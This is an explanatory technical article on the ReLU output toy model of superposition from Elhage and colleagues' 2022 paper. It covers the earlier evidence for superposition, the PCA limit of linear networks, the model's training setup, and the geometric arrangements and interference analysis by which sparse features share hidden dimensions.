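# The ReLU output toy model of superposition and its core results

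## Before 2022: features, neurons and the limit of a linear network

The ReLU output model is a very small neural network that compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and is trained to reconstruct the original. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, introduced it to study superposition, in which a network stores more features of its input than it has dimensions. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and was partly motivated by safety. A list of every feature in a network would help researchers show that certain harmful computations do not occur in it. Superposition makes such a list hard to compile because single neurons no longer correspond to single features.

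### Layers as vectors, features as directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a vector, which is a point in an m-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. A layer between the input and the output is called a hidden layer, and h stands for its vector of activations.

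To compute its activation, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Most networks then apply a nonlinear function to the result. A very simple one, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With a bias of −0.2, a weighted sum of 0.15 becomes zero and a weighted sum of 0.9 becomes 0.7. A negative bias before a ReLU acts as a threshold that removes small signals and slightly shrinks large ones.

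A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's head or a mention of a particular person. In *Zoom In*, the opening essay of OpenAI's Circuits project, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a scalar function of the input, which assigns one number to each input. They argue that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A direction can involve a single neuron or combine many. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, W_i is the direction of feature i and x_i is how strongly that feature is present. If a layer represents its features linearly, its activation vector is the sum h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, with one term for each feature.

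The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. There is still no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, or only properties that people can understand. They provisionally chose properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they concede that this definition is slightly circular. The toy model avoids this problem because each feature is one coordinate x_i of an artificial input.

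The dot product W_i · h reads feature i back from h. If all the directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the result is exactly x_i. If two directions overlap, each readout picks up part of the other feature, a false signal called interference. For example, two directions of length one at 60 degrees have a dot product of 0.5, so when feature 2 is active at 0.8 and feature 1 is absent, the readout for feature 1 is 0.4. A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer that stores more than m features cannot avoid interference.

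A network trained to reconstruct its input usually minimizes the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between each input value and its reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues multiply the squared error on feature i by I_i, the importance of that feature. An error on a feature of importance 1 therefore counts twice as much as the same error on a feature of importance 0.5.

### Neurons with several meanings

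Some neurons respond to a single feature. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves in one orientation, and others that respond to dog heads from any angle. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. One of them, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers generated to excite this neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't responding to a hidden property that all three share. Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

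*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces the observation back to 2013, when Szegedy and co-workers found that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. It also cites a 2020 study by Geva and co-workers, who found that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

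Olah and colleagues also found a neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog is present, as long as the two rarely appear in the same place. The circuit is decent evidence that the mixing doesn't happen because cars and dogs are hard to separate, since the network had already separated them. The idea that mixing saves neurons was a guess from a handful of circuits in one vision model, and they labelled the essay's main claims speculative. Many researchers at the time doubted that neurons track meaningful properties at all.

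Geometry makes the guess more plausible. At most m directions in m dimensions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m. Features along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only slightly. If the features are also rarely active, two of them are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the interference that remains.

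Research on word embeddings had provided a different kind of support a few years earlier. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied words with several meanings, such as "tie", which can mean a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening. Under a simple statistical model of how text arises, they proved that the vector of such a word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have received, with each weight equal to the share of uses that have that sense. To test this, they paired up ordinary words, replaced both words in each pair with one new token throughout the text, trained vectors for the new tokens and compared them with the predicted sums. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about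 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.75 for one embedding method and 0.77 for another. Two random vectors in the same space would score close to zero.

The same group then asked how many sense directions such a space holds. They used sparse coding, which looks for a set of directions that can be combined a few at a time to build every word vector. In 300-dimensional embeddings they settled on about 2,000 directions, with at most five for each word. The five for "tie" correspond to clothing, sports seasons, goalless draws, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is a mistake, and they report that such mistakes are common. This evidence is weaker than the test with invented words, where the researchers had created the senses and knew the right answer. Sparse coding returns as many directions as its user requests. Arora and colleagues chose 2,000 because repeated runs from different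 random starts found largely the same set. That is a sensible check, but it doesn't establish how many senses there really are.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, if two features point along (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a layer of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are orthogonal, so each feature can be recovered exactly. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by how well a decoder can recover the features, without reference to neurons.

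Mathematicians had long known that overlap need not destroy information. Compressed sensing recovers a vector of n entries from m measurements, with m much smaller than n, provided that only k entries are nonzero. Candès and Romberg (2006), in *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling*, proved that for suitable random measurements m needs to grow only in proportion to k log n, and *Do log factors matter?* (2019) gives a lower bound of about k log(n/k) for any stable method. These guarantees rely on decoders that solve an optimisation problem for every vector, which is far more than a single ReLU layer can do, so they give only an upper limit on what the toy model could store.

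### What a linear network can keep

The theory of networks without a nonlinear function suggested that training would not produce such an arrangement. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. If it has n inputs and a hidden layer of m < n neurons, it has to compress. Without a ReLU, it can only multiply by matrices and add constants. Extra linear layers do not help, because a chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one.

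In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that the squared error of the linear autoencoder has a single minimum, up to equivalent ways of writing the weights. At this minimum, the network projects its input onto the first m directions found by principal component analysis (PCA). The first is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance that is uncorrelated with those before it. The remaining error equals the variance along the discarded directions. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point, from which some small change of the weights lowers the error, so training has no worse local minimum to get stuck in.

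A linear autoencoder's weights can be written in different but equivalent ways. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (2018) points out that the learned weights span the same subspace as the principal directions but need not coincide with them. Every equivalent set of weights spans this subspace, so the network can reconstruct the same things with any of them.

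The result holds for data of any distribution. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates it for one hidden neuron. Only the covariances of the data matter, meaning how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. If the covariances match, the linear network therefore learns the same solution for features that are usually zero and occasionally large as for features that stay near their average, although superposition depends on this difference. For independent features with equal variance and different importance, the network uses its m dimensions to represent the m most important features. For each of the others, it can do no better than output the average value, which the bias supplies, leaving the variance as error.

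In a network with five features and two hidden dimensions, each feature can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a plane. If importance falls from the first feature to the fifth, the linear network has two arrows of length one at right angles, for the two most important features, and no arrows for the other three. Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in their ReLU network when they trained it on features that were always active.

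Suppose all five features are stored in the plane as arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart, with the biases at zero. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, a linear readout returns 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two arrows on the far side. The squared errors add up to 1.5. If the network instead stores two features and drops three, the error is 1 when the active feature is one of the three and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6 over the five. Shortening the five arrows lowers their error to 0.6 at best. Storing all five features therefore only matches storing two when the features are equally important, and when their importance differs, dropping the least important ones gives a lower error. Shi and colleagues show that when two features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained,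 while a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly if they are active rarely enough.

### The missing list of true features

By 2022, vision models and word embeddings had provided suggestive evidence for the superposition hypothesis, and a theorem had ruled out superposition in linear networks. Elhage and colleagues knew of no work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network. The closest work they cite is by Cheung and colleagues, who showed the related but different result that one set of weights can hold several complete models at once.

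Showing that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions requires knowing how many features it represents, and nobody has a complete list for InceptionV1 or a word embedding. Methods that extract a list of features, such as sparse coding, assume that the data consist of many rarely active parts, so their output cannot settle whether that assumption is true. Shi and colleagues still write in 2026, years after the toy model, that the features of a trained network are usually unknown and that researchers have to estimate them.

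A synthetic task avoids the problem of not knowing a network's true features. The experimenter defines the features as n numbers, chooses the probability p that each is active (its sparsity S is 1 − p) and its importance I_i, and trains a network with only m hidden dimensions to reproduce them. Each feature then has a known column in the matrix W, with length about one if the network stores the feature and about zero if it drops it. However, the inputs rely on the researchers' assumptions that real features are rare, outnumber the neurons and differ in importance.

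## September 2022: the model, its data and what training produced

Elhage and colleagues imagined a network large enough to give every feature its own neuron. The n numbers in an input x stand for the activations of those neurons. They wanted to know whether a layer with only m dimensions could store the same information and return it. A random number generator produces every input, so the experiment uses no images or text.

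### The data

In every input, each of the n features x_i is zero with probability S. With probability p = 1 − S, it is active and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features are drawn independently. Elhage and colleagues allowed each feature its own sparsity but mostly used the same S for all of them. *Demonstrating Superposition*, a reconstruction of the experiment in C, prints a sample of four inputs with five features each at p = 0.1. Two of the twenty numbers are nonzero (0.522 and 0.568), and two of the four inputs are all zeros.

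Drawing values uniformly between 0 and 1 was an arbitrary choice, and Elhage and colleagues note that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural. They made features rare because most positions in a photograph contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. They used more features (n) than hidden dimensions (m) because a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing, and a vision model every species and every manufactured object. Large language models can give facts about fairly obscure people, presumably more people than the models have neurons. This only makes the assumption plausible, because being able to give facts about a person does not prove that the network has a separate direction for that person.

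Features also differ in how useful they are. In a network that classifies dog breeds, a floppy-ear detector reduces the error a great deal, while another detector might barely change it. The model represents this difference by giving each feature an importance I_i. Importance appears only in the loss and doesn't affect the data, so it can be set independently of how often a feature occurs. Elhage and colleagues often imagined an infinite list of features whose importance falls towards zero, but they trained on finite lists to save computation.

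### The network and its loss

The ReLU output model has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has m rows and n columns, and column i is the feature direction W_i. The first step adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. The second step uses Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged, to turn the m hidden numbers back into n outputs. It then adds a bias b_i to each output and applies the ReLU. For a single output j, the calculation is

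x′_j = ReLU(‖W_j‖² x_j + Σ_{i≠j} (W_j · W_i) x_i + b_j)

where ‖W_j‖ is the length of W_j. The first term is the signal from feature j itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other features. The network has mn + n adjustable numbers, which makes 15 for five features in two dimensions and 120 for twenty features in five.

As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version, x′ = WᵀWx + b, which differs only in lacking the ReLU. Both versions minimize the same loss:

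L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The outer sum runs over the inputs and the inner sum over the features.

Elhage and colleagues used W to encode the input and Wᵀ to decode it, so that each feature i would have one unambiguous direction. A more general network would have a separate decoding matrix, which would give each feature one direction for writing and another for reading. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory post about the paper, gives the mathematical motivation. If the columns of W had length one and were all perpendicular, Wᵀ would recover the input exactly. That is impossible when n is larger than m, but if the columns are nearly perpendicular, Wᵀ should be close to the best decoder. The post acknowledges that this argument ignores the ReLU. It also explains why the hidden layer has no bias or activation function. With either, Wᵀ would no longer be the obvious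 decoder, and a separate one would roughly double the number of weights.

The shared matrix restricts what the network can learn. Because W_i · W_j equals W_j · W_i, feature 1 interferes with output 2 as strongly as feature 2 interferes with output 1. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, Henighan, Carter and colleagues kept the shared matrix but thought separate matrices would probably represent most real networks more faithfully.

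The bias lets the model output the average value (p/2 for this data) of any feature it doesn't store. A negative bias filters out small amounts of interference in the features the model stores. Elhage and colleagues included the ReLU because real networks apply an activation function when they compute with features. The ReLU is also necessary for superposition, mainly because it sets negative interference to zero.

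### Training the network

Henighan and colleagues describe the 2022 experiments as training on infinite data, meaning that the model received new random inputs throughout training. They found that the same network can store individual training examples instead of features when trained on only a small, fixed set of inputs, so a replication that reuses a small set may produce different results.

The training method seems to matter less. *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive version based on the notebook that Elhage and colleagues published, starts from random weights scaled to the size of the layers (Xavier initialization). It trains them with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and also shrinks all weights slightly (weight decay). *Demonstrating Superposition* says that the original paper doesn't specify weight decay. Its own model was trained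 with plain gradient descent, without weight decay, and still learned the paper's arrangement of five features in two dimensions. Training used 10,000 batches of 1,024 inputs and took about ten seconds.

Training is harder when features are very rare. With n = 20 and p = 0.001, about 98% of inputs contain no active feature. A batch of 1,024 inputs therefore has only about 20 with an active feature, and each feature appears about once. Henighan and colleagues, who worked at this density, note that extreme sparsity makes gradients much noisier. They used 50,000 updates, computed each one on the whole dataset, raised the learning rate to 0.001 over the first 2,500 updates and then gradually lowered it to zero. Networks with two hidden dimensions can also get stuck in a poor arrangement, so it is sensible to train several from different random starts and keep the one with the lowest loss.

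Losses from runs with different densities are not comparable, because the error shrinks as features become rarer even if the network learns nothing. A network that stores nothing and always outputs the average has a squared error per feature of p/3 − p²/4 before the importance weights, which is about 0.083 at p = 1 and 0.0003 at p = 0.001.

### Reading a trained network

The simplest way to inspect a trained network is to draw WᵀW as an n by n grid of coloured squares. The entry in row i and column j is W_i · W_j, so the diagonal holds the squared lengths of the feature directions and the other entries hold the overlaps that cause interference. Elhage and colleagues give an example with n = 20 and m = 5 in which the network behaves like a linear one. The first five diagonal entries of WᵀW are one and all the other entries are zero. The bias is zero for the five stored features and equal to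 the average feature value for the other fifteen.

WᵀW is easier to interpret than W because the hidden space has no preferred axes. Applying the same rotation to every column of W changes its entries but not WᵀW or the network's outputs. Two training runs can therefore find the same solution with very different weights.

Elhage and colleagues define superposition generally as the case in which WᵀW has no inverse. WᵀW never has an inverse when m is smaller than n, as it is here, so the definition also includes a network that keeps m features at right angles and drops the rest. They therefore calculate two numbers for each feature to distinguish features that share dimensions from features that are dropped.

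The first is the length ‖W_i‖, which is about one for a stored feature and about zero for a dropped one. It can be slightly above one when the bias is negative, because a longer W_i makes up for what the bias subtracts.

The other number measures whether a stored feature shares its dimension:

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one. Each term is the squared length of the part of W_j that lies along the direction of feature i. The sum is zero if every other feature is perpendicular to feature i. In an antipodal pair, where two features point in opposite directions, the sum is one for each feature. For five features spaced evenly around a circle, it is 1.5, because each feature's two neighbours contribute about 0.10 each and the two more distant features about 0.65 each. When the sum is one or more, the other features together can activate the direction of feature i as strongly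 as feature i can.

Squaring the overlap discards its sign, so two features that point in opposite directions get the same score as two that point in the same direction, although the ReLU can separate only the opposite pair. WᵀW shows which case applies. The score is also meaningless for a dropped feature, because a column of almost zero length has no reliable direction, so the lengths need checking before the sharing scores.

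*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still describes networks in these terms. It uses the same model with equal importances and counts the features whose directions have appreciable length. If the count is at most m, the stored features can all be perpendicular. If it is between m and n, the representation is partial, meaning features overlap and the network drops some. If it equals n, the representation is full.

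### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest experiment has five features of decreasing importance and two hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained the network at three densities. The table also gives the probability that at least two features are active in the same input, in which case interference can corrupt the value of an active feature.

| Density p | Two or more features active | What the trained network stores |
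|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 0.2 | 26% | The four most important features, as two antipodal pairs |
| 0.1 | 8% | All five features, as a pentagon |

At p = 0.2 the network represents two features in each dimension, one in the positive direction and one in the negative. It can reconstruct either feature in a pair when the other is inactive. When both are active, they partly cancel and the network loses information, but with independent features this happens to a given pair in only 4% of inputs. The network still doesn't represent the least important feature.

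At p = 0.1 the network stores all five features, arranged in a pentagon. Each active feature now raises the outputs of its two neighbours, and the ReLU removes this positive interference only if a negative bias pushes it below zero. Storing the fifth feature reduces the loss by more than this interference adds.

### Twenty features in five dimensions, and eighty in twenty

Elhage and colleagues trained larger networks to show the order in which features begin to share dimensions, since three densities and two dimensions are too few to show it. These networks have n = 20, m = 5 and I_i = 0.7^i, so each feature is 70% as important as the one before it. The fifth feature is about a quarter as important as the first, and the twentieth about 1/900 as important. They trained the ReLU model at seven densities (1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001) and the linear model, whose best solution does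 not depend on sparsity, only at 0.001.

The linear network keeps the five most important features, as the theory predicts. These five account for about 83% of the total importance, so the network's error is about 17% of that of a network that stores nothing. The ReLU network gives the same result at p = 1.

As p falls, the ReLU network stores more than five features, so their directions can no longer all be at right angles. The less important features share dimensions first, while the most important ones keep their own for longer and begin to share only gradually. This order fits the loss, which weights errors by feature importance, so the same amount of noise adds about four times as much to the loss on the first output as on the fifth.

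Features first share dimensions in antipodal pairs. As the network stores more features, it gradually moves to other geometric structures. At the lowest densities, no stored feature has its own dimension, and the network keeps adding features as p falls further. Positive interference and negative biases appear at this stage, as they do in the pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with n = 80 and m = 20, and the result looked essentially like a scaled-up version of the smaller one. They changed the importances to 0.9^i because there were more features. With 0.7^i, the eightieth feature would have counted less than a trillionth as much as the first, so storing it would have barely reduced the loss. The larger run is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on having only five hidden dimensions. It is weaker evidence about other conditions, since both experiments have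 four features per dimension and an importance that falls by a constant factor. The importance of feature m + 1 is also similar, at 17% of the top value in the small network and 12% in the large one.

### What the researchers built in and what training found

The loss only penalizes errors in the outputs and has no term that rewards storing many features or arranging them in pairs. Training determined how many features the network stored, which it dropped and the angles between the rest. The comparisons make the causes fairly clear. The ReLU network has the same architecture, importances and loss at p = 1 and p = 0.001, so the difference in what it stores comes from sparsity. At p = 0.001 the linear and ReLU networks are trained on the same kind of data, so the difference between them comes from the ReLU. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced these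 basic results from an early draft of the paper.

The researchers chose the features in advance, so a trained network cannot reveal one that they had not defined. They also made the features independent, whereas in photographs, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. Features that often occur together interfere with each other more often than the features in these runs do.

The task is also artificial, because the correct output is the input itself and the network only has to store features and read them back. Layers in real networks also compute new features from old ones, for example detecting a dog from a snout and floppy ears. An arrangement of features that works for storage might not work for this kind of computation, and the basic runs do not test it.

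The hidden layer is also simpler than most layers in a real network because it has no activation function. As a result, rotating the hidden space doesn't change the model's output. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for dimensions that the architecture singles out, for example by applying an activation function to each one separately. By that standard, the five hidden dimensions in the n = 20 experiment are not neurons. The basic runs show features in superposition, but Elhage and colleagues had to build a different model to study polysemantic neurons.

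## Why the ReLU makes it worthwhile to store extra features

The linear and ReLU networks differ only in their last step, but when features are rare, the linear network keeps m of them and the ReLU network keeps more. Elhage and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into feature benefit, which shrinks as the network represents more features accurately, and interference, which grows as feature directions overlap. The ReLU removes much of the interference when few features are active at once.

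### The loss of the linear network

In the linear network, the error in output j is

(1 − ‖W_j‖²) x_j − Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j) x_i

apart from the bias, which takes care of the average. Suppose the features are independent and have the same variance. Squaring this error and averaging over many inputs leaves only the squared coefficients, because the cross terms cancel. The loss is therefore proportional to

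Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

Elhage and colleagues reached the same expression by adapting a result of Saxe and colleagues on linear networks. The left sum is the feature benefit term, which contributes I_i for a dropped feature and nothing for a feature whose direction has length one. The right sum is interference, which is zero only if all the stored features are perpendicular. The density p affects only the variance, which multiplies both sums, so it does not change the best arrangement.

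The two sums conflict in the earlier example of five equal features in a plane. Storing two features gives a loss of 3, all from the feature benefit term. The best pentagon also has a loss of 3, with 1.8 from feature benefit and 1.2 from interference.

No arrangement brings the total below 3. Together, the two sums measure the squared distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which would return every feature perfectly. Because WᵀW passes everything through m dimensions, it can match the identity matrix in at most m independent directions. With equal importances, the remaining n − m directions add at least n − m to the total. With unequal importances, the total is at least the sum of the n − m smallest importances, and keeping the m most important features gives exactly that sum. Storing more than m features therefore can't lower the total any further.

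Each extra dimension therefore lowers a linear network's loss by the variance of one feature. *The Persian Rug* (2024), a study of much wider models, contrasts this steady decline with the much faster decline in a network with a ReLU.

### Inputs with no active feature and inputs with one

The ReLU network has no equally short formula for its whole loss, because the ReLU treats positive and negative sums differently. Elhage and colleagues instead group the inputs by the number of active features, k. The probability that one particular set of k features is active and all the others are zero is p^k(1−p)^(n−k), so

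L = Σ_k p^k (1−p)^(n−k) L_k

where L_k adds up the expected loss over every possible set of k active features. With n = 20 and p = 0.05, no feature is active in 36% of inputs, exactly one in 38%, and two or more in 26%. At p = 0.001, inputs with exactly one active feature outnumber those with several by about a hundred to one. When features are rare enough, L_0 and L_1 therefore determine the best arrangement.

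If no feature is active, the hidden vector is zero and each output equals ReLU(b_i). This gives

L_0 = Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)²

Only positive biases add to L_0. On an empty input, a linear network with a negative bias would output a negative number, but the ReLU turns that number into zero, the correct answer. The positive bias of a dropped feature still lowers the total loss, because it reduces the loss on inputs where the feature is active by more than it increases the loss on the others.

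If only feature i is active, with value x, the hidden vector is xW_i. Averaging over values between 0 and 1 gives

L_1 = Σ_i I_i ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(‖W_i‖²x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ∫₀¹ ReLU((W_i · W_j)x + b_j)² dx

The left-hand sum is again feature benefit, the error on the active feature. The right-hand sum is interference, the false signals in the outputs of the absent features. The linear loss squares every overlap, so a negative overlap adds as much loss as a positive one of the same size. In L_1, the ReLU sets an absent feature's output to zero, the correct value, whenever the overlap is negative and the bias is zero or below.

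For example, let W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1 in a single hidden dimension, with no bias. If only feature 1 is active, at 0.8, the readouts before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The linear network outputs both and has a squared error of 0.64, whereas the ReLU network outputs 0.8 and 0 and has no error. The same happens with three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Shi and colleagues point out that each overlap is −0.5, so the ReLU network recovers any single active feature exactly.

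In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and m antipodal pairs reach that number. A ReLU without a bias can therefore double the number of features stored without error, from m to 2m, when one feature is active at a time. With more than 2m features, some overlaps must be positive, and the ReLU alone doesn't remove positive interference.

Elhage and colleagues compare the interference term to the Thomson problem of placing electrons on a sphere so that their total repulsion is as small as possible. Suppose all features are equally important, a fixed number of them have directions of length one, and the biases are zero. Feature benefit is then constant, and training reduces to spreading points over an m-dimensional sphere to minimize interference. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. Electrons repel each other at any distance, while two features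 stop interfering in L_1 once they are 90 degrees apart. Three electrons on a circle settle at 120 degrees, but three features can sit at any angles of at least 90 degrees with the same L_1.

### Five equal features in two dimensions

When only one feature is active at a time, the ReLU lets a plane store four features without error, but not five. The table gives the expected squared error per input for three arrangements, assuming that all features are equally important, every stored direction has length one and every bias is zero. The values of active features are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each feature, or each pair when two are active, is equally likely to be active.

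| Arrangement | One active, no ReLU | One active, with ReLU | Two active, with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features stored, three dropped | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one feature dropped | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| Regular pentagon | 0.500 | 0.064 | 0.224 |

When a dropped feature is active, the average squared error is 1/3, because that is the average of x² between 0 and 1. If the model stores two of the five features, the active feature is a dropped one three times out of five, so the average error is 0.2. If it stores two pairs, the active feature is the dropped one only one time in five, and the ReLU removes all the interference within the pairs, so the average error is 0.067.

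The pentagon stores every feature, so all of its error is interference. The ReLU removes each feature's two overlaps of −0.81, which cause 87% of the interference in the linear network. The two overlaps of 0.31 remain and contribute an error of 2 × 0.31² / 3, or 0.064.

With the ReLU, the error falls as the network stores more features, whereas without it each added feature raises the error. Most of the improvement comes from going from two stored features to four. The fifth feature barely helps at this stage because the positive interference it causes almost cancels the benefit of storing it.

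### What the bias adds

A negative bias greatly lowers the pentagon's error. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when every input has exactly one active feature. The best regular pentagon has directions of length 1.170 and a bias of −0.282 on every output. Its error is 0.016, a quarter of the pentagon's error without a bias. Biases help the other arrangements much less. Giving the dropped feature a bias of 0.1, its average value in these data, lowers the error of the two antipodal pairs from 0.067 to 0.057. Doing the same for all three dropped features lowers the error of the first arrangement from 0.2 to 0.17.

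In the pentagon, if only feature 1 is active, with value x, each neighbour's output is ReLU(0.423x − 0.282). This is zero until x exceeds 0.67, so two thirds of the possible values cause no false signal. Larger values cause a false signal of at most 0.14. This reduces interference from 0.064 to about 0.004.

The bias also distorts the true signal. The output of feature 1 is ReLU(1.370x − 0.282), which is zero for any value below 0.21, 0.40 for a value of 0.5, and slightly too high for values above 0.76. This distortion adds about 0.011 to the loss. Without the longer arrows it would add far more, because every output would be either zero or 0.28 too low.

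Elhage and colleagues give the rule ‖W_i‖ = 1/(1 − b_i) for this lengthening, but it cannot be right if the network adds the bias, as it does in their definition of the model. For a bias of −0.282, the rule gives a length of 0.78, which is shorter than 1. A simple correction is to require that the network reconstruct a fully active feature as exactly 1, which gives ‖W_i‖² = 1 − b_i and a length of 1.13. The best length is slightly greater, because at 1.13 the network would underestimate every value between 0 and 1.

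Storing more features in the same plane requires a stronger bias. For regular polygons with up to eight corners, Chen and colleagues calculated the length and bias at which the gradient of the loss is zero. The last column follows from their values.

| Features stored in the plane | Length of each direction | Bias | Values that the network returns as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 1.17 | −0.28 | below 0.21 |
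| 6 | 1.32 | −0.62 | below 0.35 |
| 7 | 1.45 | −0.97 | below 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.55 | −1.29 | below 0.54 |

With eight features in two dimensions, the network misses an active feature more than half the time. The features stored last are therefore much less useful than the first four, even when only one feature is ever active. Chen and colleagues looked for similar solutions with nine, ten and eleven corners and found none.

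Other nonlinear functions can suppress small overlaps too. Cubing turns an overlap of 0.31 into 0.03 but leaves 1 unchanged. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analyse networks whose output function is an odd power, t^q. They measure a network's gain, which is how far its loss falls below that of a network that stores nothing. A linear network's gain is at most about pm, which is also the gain from storing m features at right angles. For an odd power q of 3 or more, they prove that the gain can be about p·m^q when p is below roughly 1/m^q and n is greater than m^q. With m = 10 and q = 3, that is a hundred times the linear network's gain, apart from constants that the theorem does not specify. Their simulations with cubes agree with this at low density and are inconclusive at higher densities.

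The proof does not cover the ReLU model, because its network has no bias and its features take positive and negative values symmetrically. It does show that a linear network is limited to m features because it is linear, and that a ReLU is only one way around this limit.

### When several features are active

All the free storage so far depends on one feature being active at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both active, output 1 is

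ReLU(‖W_1‖²x_1 + (W_1 · W_2)x_2 + b_1)

When two features are active at once, the interference adds to a true signal. If the sum is positive, the ReLU leaves the error in the output, and if the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero for that feature. A negative overlap is harmless when only one of the features is active but causes the most error when both are. For example, if an antipodal pair has values of 0.8 and 0.5, the hidden number is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the network returns 0.3 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

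Interference can also add up on the output of an absent feature. In the best pentagon, when two features that are not neighbours are both active at 0.6, each contributes 0.423 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25 to the output for the absent feature between them. The bias subtracts 0.28, so either one alone would leave that output at zero, but together they contribute 0.51 and the output is 0.23. The network also outputs zero for both active features, since they point in nearly opposite directions and cancel each other.

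If all three features in the 120-degree arrangement have the same value, their arrows sum to zero. As Shi and colleagues note, the hidden vector is then the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

The last column of the table of five features shows this damage. Going from one active feature to two doubles the error of the network that stores two features and drops three, because it has twice as many features to lose. The error of the antipodal pairs triples, and that of the unbiased pentagon grows by a factor of 3.5. Only features with perpendicular directions avoid this extra error. With two active features, the pairs still have the lowest error of the three, because sharing a dimension adds error only when both members of a pair are active, whereas a dropped feature is lost whenever it is active.

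Interference does less damage when each feature overlaps with few others. With n = 20 and p = 0.05, when one feature is active, there is a 62% chance that at least one other is active too. If the feature shares its dimension with a single antipodal partner, only that partner can disturb it, and the partner is active 5% of the time. Elhage and colleagues observed that trained networks often divide their features into small groups that do not interfere with each other, which makes L_1 more important than the number of active features suggests. In networks with thousands of features, an output may instead collect many small overlaps that together resemble Gaussian noise.

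At p = 0.1, the density at which the trained network of the earlier experiment stored all five features, the pentagon is worthwhile only with a bias. With five features, 33% of inputs have one active feature and 7% have two. Weighted by these frequencies, the error per input is 0.036 for the two antipodal pairs and 0.037 for the unbiased pentagon, so without a bias the fifth feature would not be worth storing. A bias of −0.282 makes the pentagon slightly worse when two features are active, with an error of about 0.25, but it reduces the error on inputs with one active feature enough to lower the weighted error to about 0.023. A bias on the dropped feature would lower the pairs' error only to about 0.034.

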